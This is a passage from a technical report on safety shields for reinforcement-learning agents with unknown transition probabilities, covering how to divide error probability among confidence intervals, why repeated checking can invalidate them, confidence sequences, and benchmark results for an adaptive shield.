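This would also work for a shield, because the guarantee covers all lists of values at once, including a β that the designer computes from the same data. In the benchmarks, the method needed on average 1.3 times as many samples as the best method for each model, compared with 1.5 times for the best methods that test each transition separately. These benchmarks computed a single probability for the starting state, so the advantage may be different for a shield.

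### Pairs that need little or no budget

The designer can save more by leaving out unnecessary intervals. An action with only one possible next state needs no interval, because the transition has probability 1. *Strategy Synthesis in Markov Decision Processes Under Limited Sampling Access* (Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2023) already excludes such actions when dividing δ equally.

An action with two outcomes needs only one interval, as in the doorway example. An action with three outcomes can't drop an interval in the same way, because if two of the probabilities are known to within c, the third is known only to within 2c.

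Some specifications also reduce the number of intervals needed. In an end component, the agent can stay inside a set of states forever and get from any of them to any other with probability 1. If the goal is to reach a target with no time limit, all these states have the same best chance of success, so only the actions that can leave the set need intervals. Most of the models that Meggendorfer and colleagues tested had no end components of more than one state, but in the Mars rover model this reduced the number of samples by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6.

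One can also treat a whole region as a single step and estimate only where the agent leaves it. In an example by Meggendorfer and colleagues, this replaces more than ten probabilities with two. The number of probabilities to learn is at most

(entrances) × (combinations of actions inside) × (exits),

so it quickly becomes large when the agent has choices inside the region. A region with two entrances, two exits and three states with two actions each may need 2 × 8 × 2 = 32. When Meggendorfer and colleagues tried this on regions containing loops, they found none where it saved samples. They also warn that a robot may wander around such a region for a very long time before it leaves and provides a single sample. Chains of states without loops don't have this problem.

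Leaving out everything irrelevant to the specification gave by far the largest average saving, but a few models dominate that average. The median saving over the 26 model variants is only about a factor of 5. The largest, almost 1,600, comes from a PAC-MAN model with 557 transitions. Even giving all of δ to a single interval in that model would have cut the samples needed per pair only about threefold, so most of the saving must come from pairs that no longer need sampling. If the data already exist, leaving out these pairs narrows the remaining intervals only a little.

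### Savings that survive in a shield

Because a shield also has to judge actions that the safest policy would never take, some of these savings no longer work.

If the robot in the doorway can wait there forever, the graph alone shows that the smallest risk in the doorway is 0. Someone who wanted only this number could leave both routes out of the budget. The shield would still be safe, but without intervals for the routes it would only let the robot wait.

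The shield also can't merge steps where the agent has a choice. Suppose an action takes the robot to a narrow ledge with probability 0.1, and the only two ways off the ledge fail with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6. Estimating the combined steps gives failure probabilities of 0.05 and 0.06, which are enough to judge the original action. But once the robot is on the ledge, the shield needs the 0.5 and 0.6 to judge the two ways off.

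A shield can still use the other savings:

- Single outcomes need no interval, and two outcomes need only one.
- Actions need no interval if every next state has a β of 0. The agent can then avoid unsafe states with certainty, whatever the transition probabilities are.
- Actions that stay inside an end component need no interval if the specification has no time limit. They all have the same risk, because all the possible next states have the same β.

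The last two save less in a shield with a violation budget. Without an interval, the agent can't raise the budget above its current level in one next state by lowering it in another, because the adversary could choose the state with the larger budget every time.

A limited horizon can also reduce the number of state-action pairs that need a share of the allowed error. Brorholt and colleagues judge actions by their risk over the next h steps. If every next state is at least h steps away from the nearest unsafe state, the action's risk is zero and its transition probabilities don't matter. With a short horizon, this can exclude most of the hallways.

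Shields can also use one-sided intervals, which wouldn't be enough to estimate a value from both sides. If one of two outcomes is a crash, the worst case always uses the upper end of the crash probability's interval, so the designer can set the lower end to 0 and use the whole share of the allowed error for the upper end. The table shows how many crossings the shield then needs before it can permit each route from the original doorway, with p = 0.05 and δ = 0.1.

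| Clopper-Pearson intervals | Short route, 5 crashes | Long route, no crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Four, two-sided | 252 | 86 |
| Two, two-sided | 230 | 72 |
| Two, one-sided | 208 | 59 |

The two changes together save 17% on the short route and 31% on the long one. An unequal split adds little here because the two routes have similar requirements. Shares of 0.064 and 0.036 reduce the total from 267 crossings to 265. One-sided intervals don't work for every pair. If both outcomes are ordinary states, the designer may not know in advance which has the higher β, and then needs both ends of the interval.

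Reliable knowledge of part of the model leaves even more of δ for the rest. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, study shields for agents that may misread their sensors, such as an aircraft that follows a runway centreline by camera. They assume that the aircraft's movements are known exactly and estimate only how often the vision system reports each position when the aircraft is really in another. Their Clopper-Pearson intervals and union bound therefore cover only perception errors, and none of δ is assigned to the movements. This would be a mistake if the movement model were inaccurate, because no interval would allow for its errors.

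### Which actions stay blocked

The split affects permissiveness most for actions with enough samples to be nearly convincing. Suppose an action can end in a crash, but no crash has occurred in the samples. With a one-sided interval, the shield permits the action at p = 0.05 once the number of samples reaches

ln(1/δ_i) / (−ln 0.95).

| Share δ_i | Crash-free samples needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45 |
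| 0.01 | 90 |
| 0.001 | 135 |
| 0.0001 | 180 |
| 0.000001 | 270 |

In a model with 100,000 such actions and δ = 0.1, the equal share is 0.000001. The split makes a difference only for actions with 45 to 269 crash-free samples, because those with more pass in any case and those with fewer can't pass even if they get all of δ.

Suppose that 50 doorways connect the two halves of a building, and the robot has crossed each one 150 times without crashing. Under the equal split, the shield blocks all 50, so the robot can't use any action in the far half, however well the engineers have sampled it. If the designer instead assigns each doorway an allowed error of 0.001, the shield permits them all. This uses half of δ and raises the requirement for each of the other 99,950 actions from 270 crash-free samples to 283. Blocking the doorways would barely change the number of permitted actions, since they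 are only 0.05% of the total, but it would confine the robot to half the building.

Reallocating δ doesn't help with very rare actions. If a log contains 12 crossings by the short route, all without a crash, the upper end of the interval is 0.17 even when that route gets all of δ. The engineers need more data, and if they use a simulator they can try the rare action more often. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, who sampled every pair equally often, suggest that better learning techniques could reduce the number of samples in future.

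Meggendorfer and colleagues plan to find important states automatically using gradient descent, a method that improves a solution in small steps. It would look for the states where a larger share of δ would do most to make the overall value more precise. This could mislead a shield's designer. In the doorway without the option of waiting, the smallest worst-case risk comes from the long route. Slightly narrowing the interval for the short route doesn't change that risk, so the method would not give the short route a larger share. But the shield may need that larger share to permit the short route. The designer should therefore use guessed probabilities or pilot data to judge a split by the reward the agent can earn under the resulting shield, or by which actions the shield permits.

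## Do the intervals stay valid when the shielded agent collects its own data?

All the intervals so far assume that engineers fix the number of samples of each state-action pair before collecting any. An agent that gathers data while it runs visits each pair a random number of times, and its shield may change during the run. Only some of this adaptation invalidates the intervals.

### What the agent's choices can and cannot change

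Choosing actions based on past data does not by itself invalidate the intervals. Suppose the outcomes of the short route were drawn in advance and written on a stack of cards, and the robot turns over the next card each time it takes that route. Its experience can affect when it turns over a card, but not what the card shows. The tenth card shows a crash with probability 0.02, whether the robot reaches it in its tenth episode or its thousandth. Kueffner and colleagues use this property of MDPs to treat the samples of each state-action pair as independent draws, even though their algorithm uses earlier results to choose where to sample next. The property requires the state to include everything that affects the outcome. If the robot takes the short route only when the floor is dry, and the state doesn't record whether the floor is dry, the observed crash frequency provides little information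 about the risk on wet days.

Letting the outcomes decide how many cards the robot turns over is not harmless. Suppose engineers send the robot through the gap between the shelves, where the true crash probability is P = 0.1, until it crashes on the Nth crossing, and then report 1/N. In 10% of cases the robot crashes immediately and the estimate is 1. The average estimate is

−P ln P / (1 − P) ≈ 0.256,

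about two and a half times the true value. With a fixed N, the average frequency would be exactly 0.1. Each crossing is still a fair draw, so the bias comes entirely from the stopping rule.

The Clopper-Pearson interval stays valid under this stopping rule, even though the estimate is biased. Its lower end exceeds P only if the crash comes so early that the probability of a crash by then was below δ_T/2, so this happens with probability below δ_T/2. A similar argument works for the upper end. Other stopping rules do make the interval invalid.

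### Three ways to lose the guarantee

Suppose one of the earlier gaps has a true crash probability of 0.051, just above p = 0.05, and its one-sided Clopper-Pearson interval uses the whole error probability δ = 0.1. The shield should permit this gap in at most 10% of datasets. The table lists every number of crossings up to 132 at which the gap can change from blocked to permitted.

| Crossings | Crashes allowed | Chance of permitting at this count | Chance of permitting at this or an earlier count |
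|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 77 | 1 | 9.1% | 13.8% |
| 105 | 2 | 9.2% | 16.7% |
| 132 | 3 | 9.1% | 18.8% |

Random visit counts can cause an error even if engineers build only one shield, after a fixed number of episodes. Suppose the robot crosses the gap 45 times. If it has crashed at least once, it comes back for another 32 crossings; otherwise, it spends the remaining episodes elsewhere in the building. The final dataset contains either 45 or 77 crossings, and the shield permits the gap 13.8% of the time.

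Repeatedly rebuilding the shield creates a different problem, because a guarantee for the whole training period requires every shield used to be correct. If engineers build a new shield at each of the four counts and let the robot run under it, the chance that at least one shield permits the gap is 18.8%. With ten shields, each using the full δ = 0.1, the union bound on the chance of a false interval is 10 × 0.1 = 1, which guarantees nothing. The true chance is lower because later datasets include the earlier ones. In the table, the four separate chances add up to 37%, about twice the actual 18.8%. If the engineers discard the first nine shields and deploy the tenth, only the tenth has to be correct.

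The third mistake is to stop sampling once the shield looks permissive enough. Engineers who do this will, in 18.8% of cases, deploy a shield that permits the gap within 132 crossings, and more often if they continue sampling. This is harder to correct than a fixed schedule of ten shields, where they could divide δ by ten, because nobody knows in advance how many checks there will be.

These errors mostly affect actions that are only slightly too dangerous to permit. For a gap with a crash probability of 0.1, the four checks together wrongly permit the action only about 1% of the time. But a guarantee with confidence 1 − δ is supposed to hold whatever the true probabilities are.

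### What happens with unlimited checking

Kueffner and colleagues showed in June 2026 how badly repeated checking can fail. Their argument uses the law of the iterated logarithm, which Aleksandr Khinchin published in 1924. After n trials, a frequency typically differs from P by about √(P(1 − P)/n). Over an infinite series of trials, however, it keeps making larger excursions, whose size comes arbitrarily close to

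√( 2P(1 − P) ln ln n / n ).

The width of a fixed-sample interval is proportional to √(ln(1/δ_T)/n). Because ln ln n grows without limit, although extremely slowly, while ln(1/δ_T) stays fixed, some excursions eventually carry the frequency farther from P than the interval's width, and the interval then excludes P. For P = 1/2 and small enough δ_T, the probability that every interval in the infinite sequence is correct is therefore zero. This applies to Hoeffding's interval, Clopper-Pearson and any other interval that always contains the observed frequency and shrinks at the best possible rate.

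In their counterexample, an algorithm stops with a false answer every time. An agent reaches its goal in two steps, the first of which succeeds with probability P and the second always. The algorithm has hardly sampled the second step, so its interval there is still 0 to 1. If the interval for the first step runs from L to U, the probability of reaching the goal could be anything from 0 to U. The algorithm keeps sampling the first step and stops once this range is narrower than a required precision ε. If ε happens to equal P, the algorithm stops exactly when U falls below P, and the law of the iterated logarithm guarantees that this will happen. (The printed example mixes up the indices of the two steps, but the argument works in this form.)

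The example requires a coincidence between ε and P, very uneven sampling and a very large number of samples. With P = 1/2 and δ_T = 0.1, the excursions exceed Hoeffding's half-width only when ln n exceeds 2/δ_T = 20, which takes about 485 million samples. Rare events require far more, because their excursions are smaller while Hoeffding's half-width stays the same. Kueffner and colleagues acknowledge that they found no existing implementation with Hoeffding's inequality that reliably fails.

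Kueffner and colleagues also give a simpler example with one unknown transition, where sampling stops once the interval is narrow enough. Hoeffding's interval stays valid because its width depends only on N unless it is cut off at 0 or 1, so the stopping point is effectively fixed in advance. The width of the Clopper-Pearson interval also depends on the number of crashes, so stopping this way can make the interval invalid. Their paper cites a 2010 analysis by Frey in which this procedure fails for certain parameters. The table above shows a similar failure after only 77 crossings.

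### Which earlier methods have the flaw

Many algorithms for analysing an unknown MDP repeat three steps: they collect samples, compute intervals and solve the resulting interval MDP. If the answer is too imprecise, they collect more samples. Kueffner and colleagues write that most of these methods use the full δ in every round, which invalidates their proofs. They name six works:

- Weininger and colleagues (2021), on games that model the tracking of information flows
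- Agarwal and colleagues (2022), on long-run average rewards
- Suilen, Simão and colleagues (2022), who introduced linearly updating intervals for learning MDPs
- Baier and colleagues (2023), on finding good strategies with limited access to samples
- Badings and colleagues (2023), on controlling systems with irregular noise
- Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2024), on learning to satisfy specifications in temporal logic

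A method that stops when its result looks precise may be more likely to stop on a misleading dataset. The old proofs rely on the flawed argument that only the last round matters, because the algorithm discards all earlier answers. This assumes that an interval is no more likely to be false when the algorithm stops than at any other time. Two of the four critics have an interest in defending the old proofs, since Weininger co-wrote the first work on the list and Wienhöft the fourth, which makes the criticism more credible. The criticism shows that the proofs are incomplete, but not that the published results are wrong.

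### Is the adaptive shield affected?

None of the six works is about shields, but the August 2026 adaptive shield by Brorholt and colleagues follows a similar pattern. By default, their algorithm builds a new shield from all the data every 1,000 episodes. The variant with Hoeffding intervals sets δ = 0.1 and divides it among the transitions, but not among the successive shields.

A run of 10,000 episodes uses ten shields. The first is based on no data, so its intervals are wide enough to be almost trivially correct. For the other nine, the union bound on the probability of any error is 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, which leaves only 10% confidence that all nine are correct. If the algorithm builds a shield every 250 episodes, the shortest delay in the experiments, the union bound gives no guarantee.

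The last shield, considered alone, has fewer problems because the number of episodes is fixed in advance, so nobody stops training at a favourable moment. But the number of visits to each pair is still random and depends on earlier outcomes, so the usual proof doesn't establish a confidence of 1 − δ for this shield either. The proof also doesn't cover intervals centred on smoothed estimates.

Hoeffding's inequality gives such wide intervals for rare events that the extra width probably covers most of the error from repeated use. Brorholt and colleagues don't state a theorem about safety over the whole of training, and their default intervals have no guarantee. Their paper doesn't cite the criticism from two months earlier. Anyone who uses the Hoeffding variant for its stated 90% confidence should correct the intervals first.

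### An interval for every possible count

A simple correction is to define, before the robot turns over the first card in the stack, an interval for every count it might reach, from 1 to some maximum N_max. Each is an ordinary fixed-sample interval with error probability δ_i/N_max, where δ_i is the pair's share of the total error probability. By the union bound, all of them are correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ_i, so this guarantee covers the interval for whatever count the robot reaches.

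This solves all three problems. The engineers can rebuild the shield as often as they like and stop at any time without dividing δ any further, because every interval their choices can lead to is already on the list.

Researchers who study regret, the gap between a learner's total loss and that of the best fixed policy in hindsight, have long used intervals of this kind. Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026), in *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, adopt one from Jin and colleagues (2020). With f as the observed frequency, n as the number of visits, S states, A actions and T episodes, its half-width is

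2√(f ι / n) + 14ι / (3n), where ι = ln(SAT/δ).

In their setting, the agent visits each pair at most once per episode, so T is the largest possible count. All the intervals are correct in all episodes with probability at least 1 − 4δ. Because T appears inside a logarithm, allowing for any number of samples up to T widens the intervals fairly little. However, the constants are designed for proofs about long-run behaviour. In the doorway example, with 1,000 episodes and an overall error probability of 0.1, 10 crashes in 500 crossings give an upper end of about 0.18, so a shield would do better to apply the same union bound to Clopper-Pearson intervals.

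### A smaller share for each check

A maximum count isn't necessary if the shares get smaller over time. Ashok and colleagues give the ith round of their algorithm an error probability of δ/2^i. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, the total never exceeds δ, however many rounds the algorithm runs. An engineer can therefore stop it at any time and use its current answer. Kueffner and colleagues consider this the only sound method among those they reviewed, although they found that its original program didn't divide the error probability correctly.

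Strictly speaking, this still leaves the problem of random visit counts, because how often a pair is sampled in each round depends on earlier outcomes. Kueffner and colleagues avoid this problem by reversing the order of division, first dividing δ among the state-action pairs and then dividing each pair's share among preset visit counts. For example, the tool might compute an interval when the robot has taken the short route 100 times and update it only at 200 and 400. Each interval belongs to a count fixed in advance, so the union bound applies.

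The shares have to suit the spacing of the checks. Suppose a shield's designer updates the interval for the short route after every 100 crossings and halves the share each time. The term ln(2/δ_T) in Hoeffding's formula then grows in proportion to the number of samples, so the half-width never falls below

√( ln 2 / (2 × 100) ) ≈ 0.059.

With a crash frequency of 0.02, the upper end would stay above 0.078, and the shield would never permit the route at p = 0.05. If the ith check receives a share of 6/(π²i²) instead, the shares still sum to 1, but the half-width shrinks to zero. After 100 checks, with an error probability of 0.05 for the whole route, the upper end is about 0.046 and the shield permits the route. Halving the share at each check works well if the counts double between checks, because there are then far fewer checks.

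### Betting against a crash probability

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value with probability at least 1 − δ_i. A union bound over every sample size produces a confidence sequence, but it treats overlapping datasets almost as if they were separate experiments. Better constructions account for the overlap.

One is the test that Kueffner and colleagues apply to whole distributions. For a single crash probability, it works like a series of bets. Suppose someone claims that the short route has a crash probability of q. A sceptic starts with a stake of 1 and predicts each outcome before the robot crosses. After k crashes in n crossings, the sceptic predicts a crash with probability

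u = (k + 1) / (n + 2).

After each crossing, the stake is multiplied by the sceptic's probability for the actual outcome, divided by its probability under the claim. If the claim is true, the expected factor is

q × u/q + (1 − q) × (1 − u)/(1 − q) = u + (1 − u) = 1.

The sceptic therefore can't expect to gain anything, however cleverly the predictions use past data. Statisticians call a process of this kind a test martingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/δ_i is at most δ_i. Otherwise, a sceptic who stopped playing as soon as the stake reached 1/δ_i would have an average final stake above δ_i × 1/δ_i = 1, which is impossible in a fair game.

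The confidence sequence consists of all values of q against which the stake has not exceeded 1/δ_i. The true probability is ever excluded with probability at most δ_i, because this requires the sceptic to win a fair game by that margin. After N crossings with k crashes, the factors multiply out to

1 / ( (N + 1) × Pr(exactly k crashes in N crossings if the crash probability is q) ).

The designer therefore only has to exclude every q that gives the observed number of crashes a probability below δ_i/(N + 1). Kueffner and colleagues call this version the beta test because the sceptic's predictions come from a beta distribution.

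If the long route produces no crashes and δ_i = 0.05, the sceptic's stake against the claim q = 0.05 falls at first, because the early predictions of a crash are far too high. From the 20th crossing on, the predicted crash probability is below 0.05, so the stake grows. It passes 1/δ_i = 20 at the 158th crossing. The claim is then excluded, and the shield can permit the route.

On the short route, 10 crashes in 500 crossings give an interval with an upper end of about 0.053, slightly too high for the shield to permit the route. With 12 crashes in 600 crossings, the shield permits it. The table compares this method with the others, using two-sided Clopper-Pearson intervals and δ_i = 0.05 for each route. For the short route, it lists the smallest multiple of 50 crossings at which the shield permits the route with an observed crash rate of exactly 2%.

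| Method | Long route, no crashes | Short route, 2% crashes |
|---|---|---|
| One count, fixed in advance | 72 | 250 |
| Checks at 100, 200, 400, …, with halved shares | 100 | 400 |
| Beta test, valid at every count | 158 | 600 |
| Union bound over 1,000 counts | 207 | 750 |

Being able to stop at any time requires roughly twice as many samples in this example. The doubling schedule looks better than the beta test, but its intervals don't improve between checks. If the robot has taken the short route 390 times, the shield still uses the interval from its 200th crossing. Kueffner and colleagues found the same pattern in their tests on single distributions, with good intervals at the scheduled counts and no improvement between them.

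Engineers who want to choose freely when to stop need a confidence sequence. If a series of intervals has more than a δ_i chance of ever missing the true probability, a rule that stops at the first miss will report a false interval with probability greater than δ_i. Kueffner and colleagues prove that correctness under every stopping rule is equivalent to correctness at all counts at once. Engineers can use narrower intervals only if they restrict the possible stopping times in advance.

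### The benchmarks and the factor of 50

Kueffner and colleagues tested 20 methods on 15 models, running each combination ten times with a two-minute limit per run. Each method had to find the highest probability of reaching a target from the starting state, to a given precision. For each model, they divided the number of samples a method needed by the number the best method needed. A method's score is the geometric mean of these ratios over all models. A timeout counted as twice the samples of the worst method.

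| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Method of Ashok and colleagues, reimplemented | 50 |
| Similar rounds, with a much smaller first batch | 22 |
| The same with Clopper-Pearson instead of Hoeffding | 19 |
| The same with more frequent rounds | 5.9 |
| Clopper-Pearson at preset counts of each pair | 1.6 |
| Beta test for each transition | 1.5 |
| Test of the whole distribution | 1.3 |

The reported 50-fold reduction compares the old method with whichever method did best on each model, but a user has to choose one method beforehand. The old method needed about 38 times (50/1.3) as many samples as the test of the whole distribution. This is still a large difference, and the old method in the comparison already included several corrections and improvements.

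Using the data sooner and more often improved the score much more than better statistical formulas did. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with Clopper-Pearson reduced the score only from 22 to 19. The new tool can update its estimates after every sample and direct the next samples to where they seem most useful, whereas the old method has to complete a whole batch first.

Testing whole distributions helps most when actions have many possible next states. On a pursuit model with about three next states per action, this test needed roughly 317,000 samples, compared with 1.35 million for the beta test and 10 million for the old method. It has no such advantage in the doorway, where each route has only two outcomes.

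The required precision was coarse for a shield. It was 0.05 for seven of the models and larger for the other eight, including 0.7 and 0.9 for two models of wireless networks. A shield that has to distinguish a risk of 0.04 from one of 0.06 needs much narrower intervals, and the benchmarks don't show whether the savings would be similar at that precision.

### What a shield needs in addition

The tool solves a model-checking problem and uses samples only to estimate a probability. Kueffner and colleagues state that their algorithm deliberately explores unsafe states, whereas safe learning has to protect the agent while it explores. Their theorem therefore guarantees a correct interval for the final answer but does not limit the number of crashes during sampling.

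Confidence sequences can be used in a shield without changes. The designer divides δ among all the state-action pairs before training and computes each shield from the current intervals. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals are correct throughout training, and so is every shield computed from them, even if the shield changes after every episode. As long as the intervals are correct, each new run under a violation-budget shield has a violation probability of at most p, given the data collected before it.

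It also helps to intersect each new interval with all the earlier ones. This doesn't lower the confidence level, because the guarantee already covers all the intervals being correct at once. The intervals can then only shrink, so the worst-case risks can only fall, and an action that has passed the threshold θ is never blocked again. The agent therefore never has to relearn its behaviour because it has lost a permitted action. If two intervals for the same transition don't overlap, at least one of them must be wrong, and the engineers know that the guarantee has failed.

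With overlapping intervals, a violation-budget shield can change in the middle of a run. The proof for a fixed shield only requires that the expected budget doesn't increase at the next step, which is true as long as the intervals used at that step contain the true probabilities. The agent can't get stuck either, because the smallest worst-case risk β of its current state can't have risen since the agent received its budget.

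When the shield blocks an action, the confidence sequence for that action stays valid but can't narrow until the agent collects new samples of it.

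## Can an agent explore enough to loosen its shield without breaking the bound?

An action with too few samples can therefore stay blocked forever. If the robot has never taken the short route from the doorway, the interval for that route's crash probability is 0 to 1, and it will be the same after a thousand more episodes under the shield. The true risk of 0.02 would be acceptable at p = 0.05, but the shield keeps the robot from collecting the samples that would show this.

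The worst-case risk alone doesn't distinguish a dangerous action from an unknown one. An action that led to a crash in 300 of 1,000 trials and an action that nobody has tried both have a worst-case risk above the limit, so the shield blocks both. The lower ends of their risk intervals differ, at about 0.27 and 0, but a robust shield doesn't use them to tell the two actions apart.

The same circle can occur without a shield. Baier and colleagues warn that an agent that always samples the action with the highest guaranteed reward may only repeat what it already knows, so they make it choose at random some of the time. In *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Simão and colleagues (2022) have the agent explore optimistically, assuming the best probabilities within the intervals, and then return a policy computed for the worst ones. This is efficient, but it gives no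 protection while the agent explores.

### An adaptive shield

Alternating between exploration and shield construction is not a new idea. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, start with an unknown MDP, let the agent explore, learn a simplified model from its recorded runs and build a shield from the model. The adaptive shield of Brorholt and colleagues assumes a known graph and learns only the probabilities. With its default settings, the algorithm works as follows:

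1. Before the first episode and after every 1,000 episodes, it computes intervals from all the transitions counted so far and builds a new robust shield.
2. At each step, with probability 0.95, the agent takes the permitted action with the highest learned value.
3. With probability 0.05, it picks at random from all the available actions, including blocked ones.
4. The algorithm adds the resulting transition to the counts and updates the learned values.

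The random choices let the agent learn whether blocked actions are safe. They also remove any useful bound on violations during training, even if every interval is correct. Over 20 steps, the chance of at least one random choice is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and over 100 steps it is 99.4%. Suppose every state has four actions, three harmless and one fatal. A perfect shield would block the fatal action everywhere, but the agent would still take it with probability 0.0125 per step and crash in about 72% of 100-step episodes.

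In general, if an agent obeys a violation-budget shield except for random choices with probability ε per step, its violation probability over T steps is at most

p + 1 − (1 − ε)^T.

Until the first random choice, the agent behaves like one that always obeys the shield. After that, the formula treats a safety violation as certain. To keep the total at 0.05 over 100 steps with p = 0.01, ε would have to be about 0.0004, less than a hundredth of the default.

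Brorholt and colleagues don't claim a bound for training. One of their three goals is to keep violations low during training, which they say competes with the other two, a high reward and a final policy that meets the safety threshold. Their default linearly updating intervals also have no PAC guarantee, so there would be no confidence level to report even without the random choices.

### Results in five environments

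Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations and repeated each run 100 times. They used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that stores an estimated value for every state-action pair, with an action threshold θ = 0.05 and a horizon of 100 steps. The agents faced these tasks:

- **Aircraft:** avoid another plane that changes altitude at random.
- **Antlion:** get around a predator, with a growing risk of slipping towards it at close range.
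- **Sinkholes:** reach goals of different value without falling into holes.
- **Crossroads:** choose between a safe road and a more rewarding, dangerous one.
- **Gravity:** visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it.

For comparison, one agent had a penalty for violations but no shield, and another had a shield computed from the true probabilities. In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as the shield computed from the true probabilities. The unshielded agent was generally less safe. In the gravity environment, its final policy crashed in 99.2% of episodes because the rewards outweighed the penalty.

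The table gives the average reward and the share of unsafe episodes under the final policies, for three intervals between shield updates. Brorholt and colleagues calculated the unsafe shares with a model checker rather than estimating them from a small number of test episodes.

| Environment | States | Update every 250 episodes | Every 1,000 (default) | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | 14.94, 12.9% | 14.89, 8.3% | 14.72, 7.0% |
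| Antlion | 400 | −10.74, 9.7% | 5.27, 4.5% | 6.06, 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 400 | 78.71, 5.4% | 57.05, 3.6% | 57.93, 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 202 | 5.12, 0.0% | 5.12, 0.0% | 5.12, 0.0% |
| Gravity | 2,000 | −2.32, 0.0% | 8.27, 3.9% | 12.92, 8.2% |

Frequent updates made the final policy less safe in the aircraft and antlion environments, and much less rewarding in the antlion case, even though each shield used fresher data. The likely reason is that the first shield barely restricts the agent. It has no data, so almost every action looks equally bad, and the fallback rule permits all actions whose worst-case risks are nearly tied. A late first update gives the agent more time to explore before the shield confines it to the actions it happens to have sampled most. Sinkholes is an exception, with higher rewards under frequent updates, and Brorholt and colleagues conclude that no single delay is best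 everywhere.

Not knowing the probabilities lowers reward most clearly in the gravity environment. With the true-model shield, the agent earned 19.86 and crashed in 4.5% of episodes. The default adaptive shield was about as safe but earned less than half as much. A robust shield with Hoeffding intervals produced no crashes and a reward of −2.56, which suggests that the agent visited few checkpoints or none. In the antlion environment, however, the Hoeffding shield did better than the default, with a reward of 6.33 and 2.8% unsafe episodes. Wide intervals reduce performance most when the agent has to go near danger to earn reward.

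With shields built on point estimates, the agent almost never left the area around its starting position in the antlion environment. The heavy smoothing of these estimates probably made slipping towards the predator look far more common than it is.

Brorholt and colleagues also tried limiting the random choices to permitted actions. The agent then generally stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route. In some environments the first route was good enough, but in the antlion and gravity environments the agent missed better ones. A bound on training violations would therefore have reduced the agent's reward in those two.

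### Why the robust shield kept a dangerous route

The default shield's final aircraft policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, although θ was 0.05. θ limits the risk of each action, so the risk over a whole episode can exceed it. But in this environment the shield mostly used the fallback rule, so θ often did not apply.

The other plane moves at random, and learning its behaviour takes more data than learning the position of a fixed obstacle. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent finds an imperfect route early on and flies it often. The intervals for that route become narrow, so its worst-case risk looks lower than that of less familiar routes. Later shields keep the agent on this route, even if a safer one exists.

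Suppose a familiar action has a true crash risk of 0.08 and has led to 80 crashes in 1,000 trials, while an alternative has a true risk of 0.03 and no crashes in 20 trials. Starting from an interval that covers almost the whole range from 0 to 1, the linearly updating method gives the familiar action an upper end of (10 + 80)/(10 + 1,000), or 0.089, and the alternative 10/30, or 0.33. Neither is below 0.05, so the fallback applies. It permits only actions within κ = 0.01 of the lowest upper end, so it permits the familiar action and blocks the safer alternative.

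If crashes occur at the expected rate, the alternative would need about 130 trials before the shield permitted it. In a state with four actions, an agent that explores at random with probability 0.05 picks the alternative this way once every 80 visits on average, so 130 trials take over 10,000 visits to that state. Exploring at this rate can loosen the shield in principle, but may not do so within a realistic training period.

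The fallback causes this reversal. If the shield blocked both actions, it would be overcautious but wouldn't steer the agent towards the worse one. Optimistic shields avoid the problem by letting the agent sample the alternative until the data count against it. With the best non-robust shield, at most 5.2% of aircraft episodes were unsafe.

### Danger beyond the horizon

A shield can also fail because it checks too few steps ahead, as in the crossroads environment. The agent chooses a road at the start and then follows it for 100 steps. The safe road earns 5.12 on average. The other road earns 9.57 but ends in an unsafe state in 40.1% of episodes. With a horizon of 100 steps or more, the shield kept the agent on the safe road. With every tested horizon up to 75 steps, the final policy took the dangerous road, as it did without a shield.

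At the crossroads, a shield with a horizon of 75 doesn't count the last 25 steps. By the time those steps come within the horizon, the agent is already on the dangerous road and can't turn back, so the shield has no safer action to permit.

This explains the result only if most of the danger lies near the end of the road. If the risk were the same at every step, it would be about 0.5% per step, and the risk over even a 12-step horizon would be about 6%, which is above θ. Another possible explanation is that the specification required the agent to reach the end of the road as well as stay safe. Neither road could then meet it within 75 steps, so the fallback would permit both. Either way, the horizon has to cover every step at which an early choice can still cause harm.

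In the gravity environment, reward and the share of unsafe episodes fell gradually as the horizon lengthened. With a horizon of 6 steps, the reward was 24.61 and 47.1% of episodes were unsafe. With a horizon of 200, the reward was 1.24 and 1.5% were unsafe. A longer horizon makes the shield account for later steps, but it also makes the shield more cautious because the worst case accumulates over more steps.

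### Other ways to get the missing samples

The table compares several ways out of the circle by the protection they give during real training runs.

| Source of the missing samples | Bound on violations per training run | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic shield | None | — |
| Random choices among all actions at every step | None of practical use over long runs | — |
| Simulator, before the first real run | p, with confidence 1 − δ | The simulator has the true probabilities |
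| Permitted actions that reveal the risk of blocked ones | Depends on the method | The assumed link between the actions is correct |
| Free exploration in a small share of runs | p on average over the random choice of run | A known policy has a violation probability below p |
| Exploration within a violation budget | p, with confidence 1 − δ | The intervals are valid at every count, and some policy has a worst-case risk below p |

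An optimistic shield assumes the most favourable probabilities in its intervals, so if the intervals are correct, the risk it computes is at most the true risk. With confidence 1 − δ, it therefore never blocks an action whose true risk is within the threshold. This is the reverse of the robust guarantee, and it does not limit the risk of the actions the shield permits.

The agent commits violations while it explores. Suppose the gap between the shelves has a true crash probability of 0.1. With a one-sided Clopper-Pearson interval and an error share of 0.05, the shield blocks the gap only once the interval's lower end passes 0.05, which happens after 80 crossings with 8 crashes. The shield excludes an action that always ends in a crash sooner, but with an error share of one in a million it still takes five crashes, and a large model may contain thousands of such actions. This is acceptable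 in a computer game or where a violation does little harm. Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and gradually making it stricter, which would concentrate the violations early in training but not limit their number.

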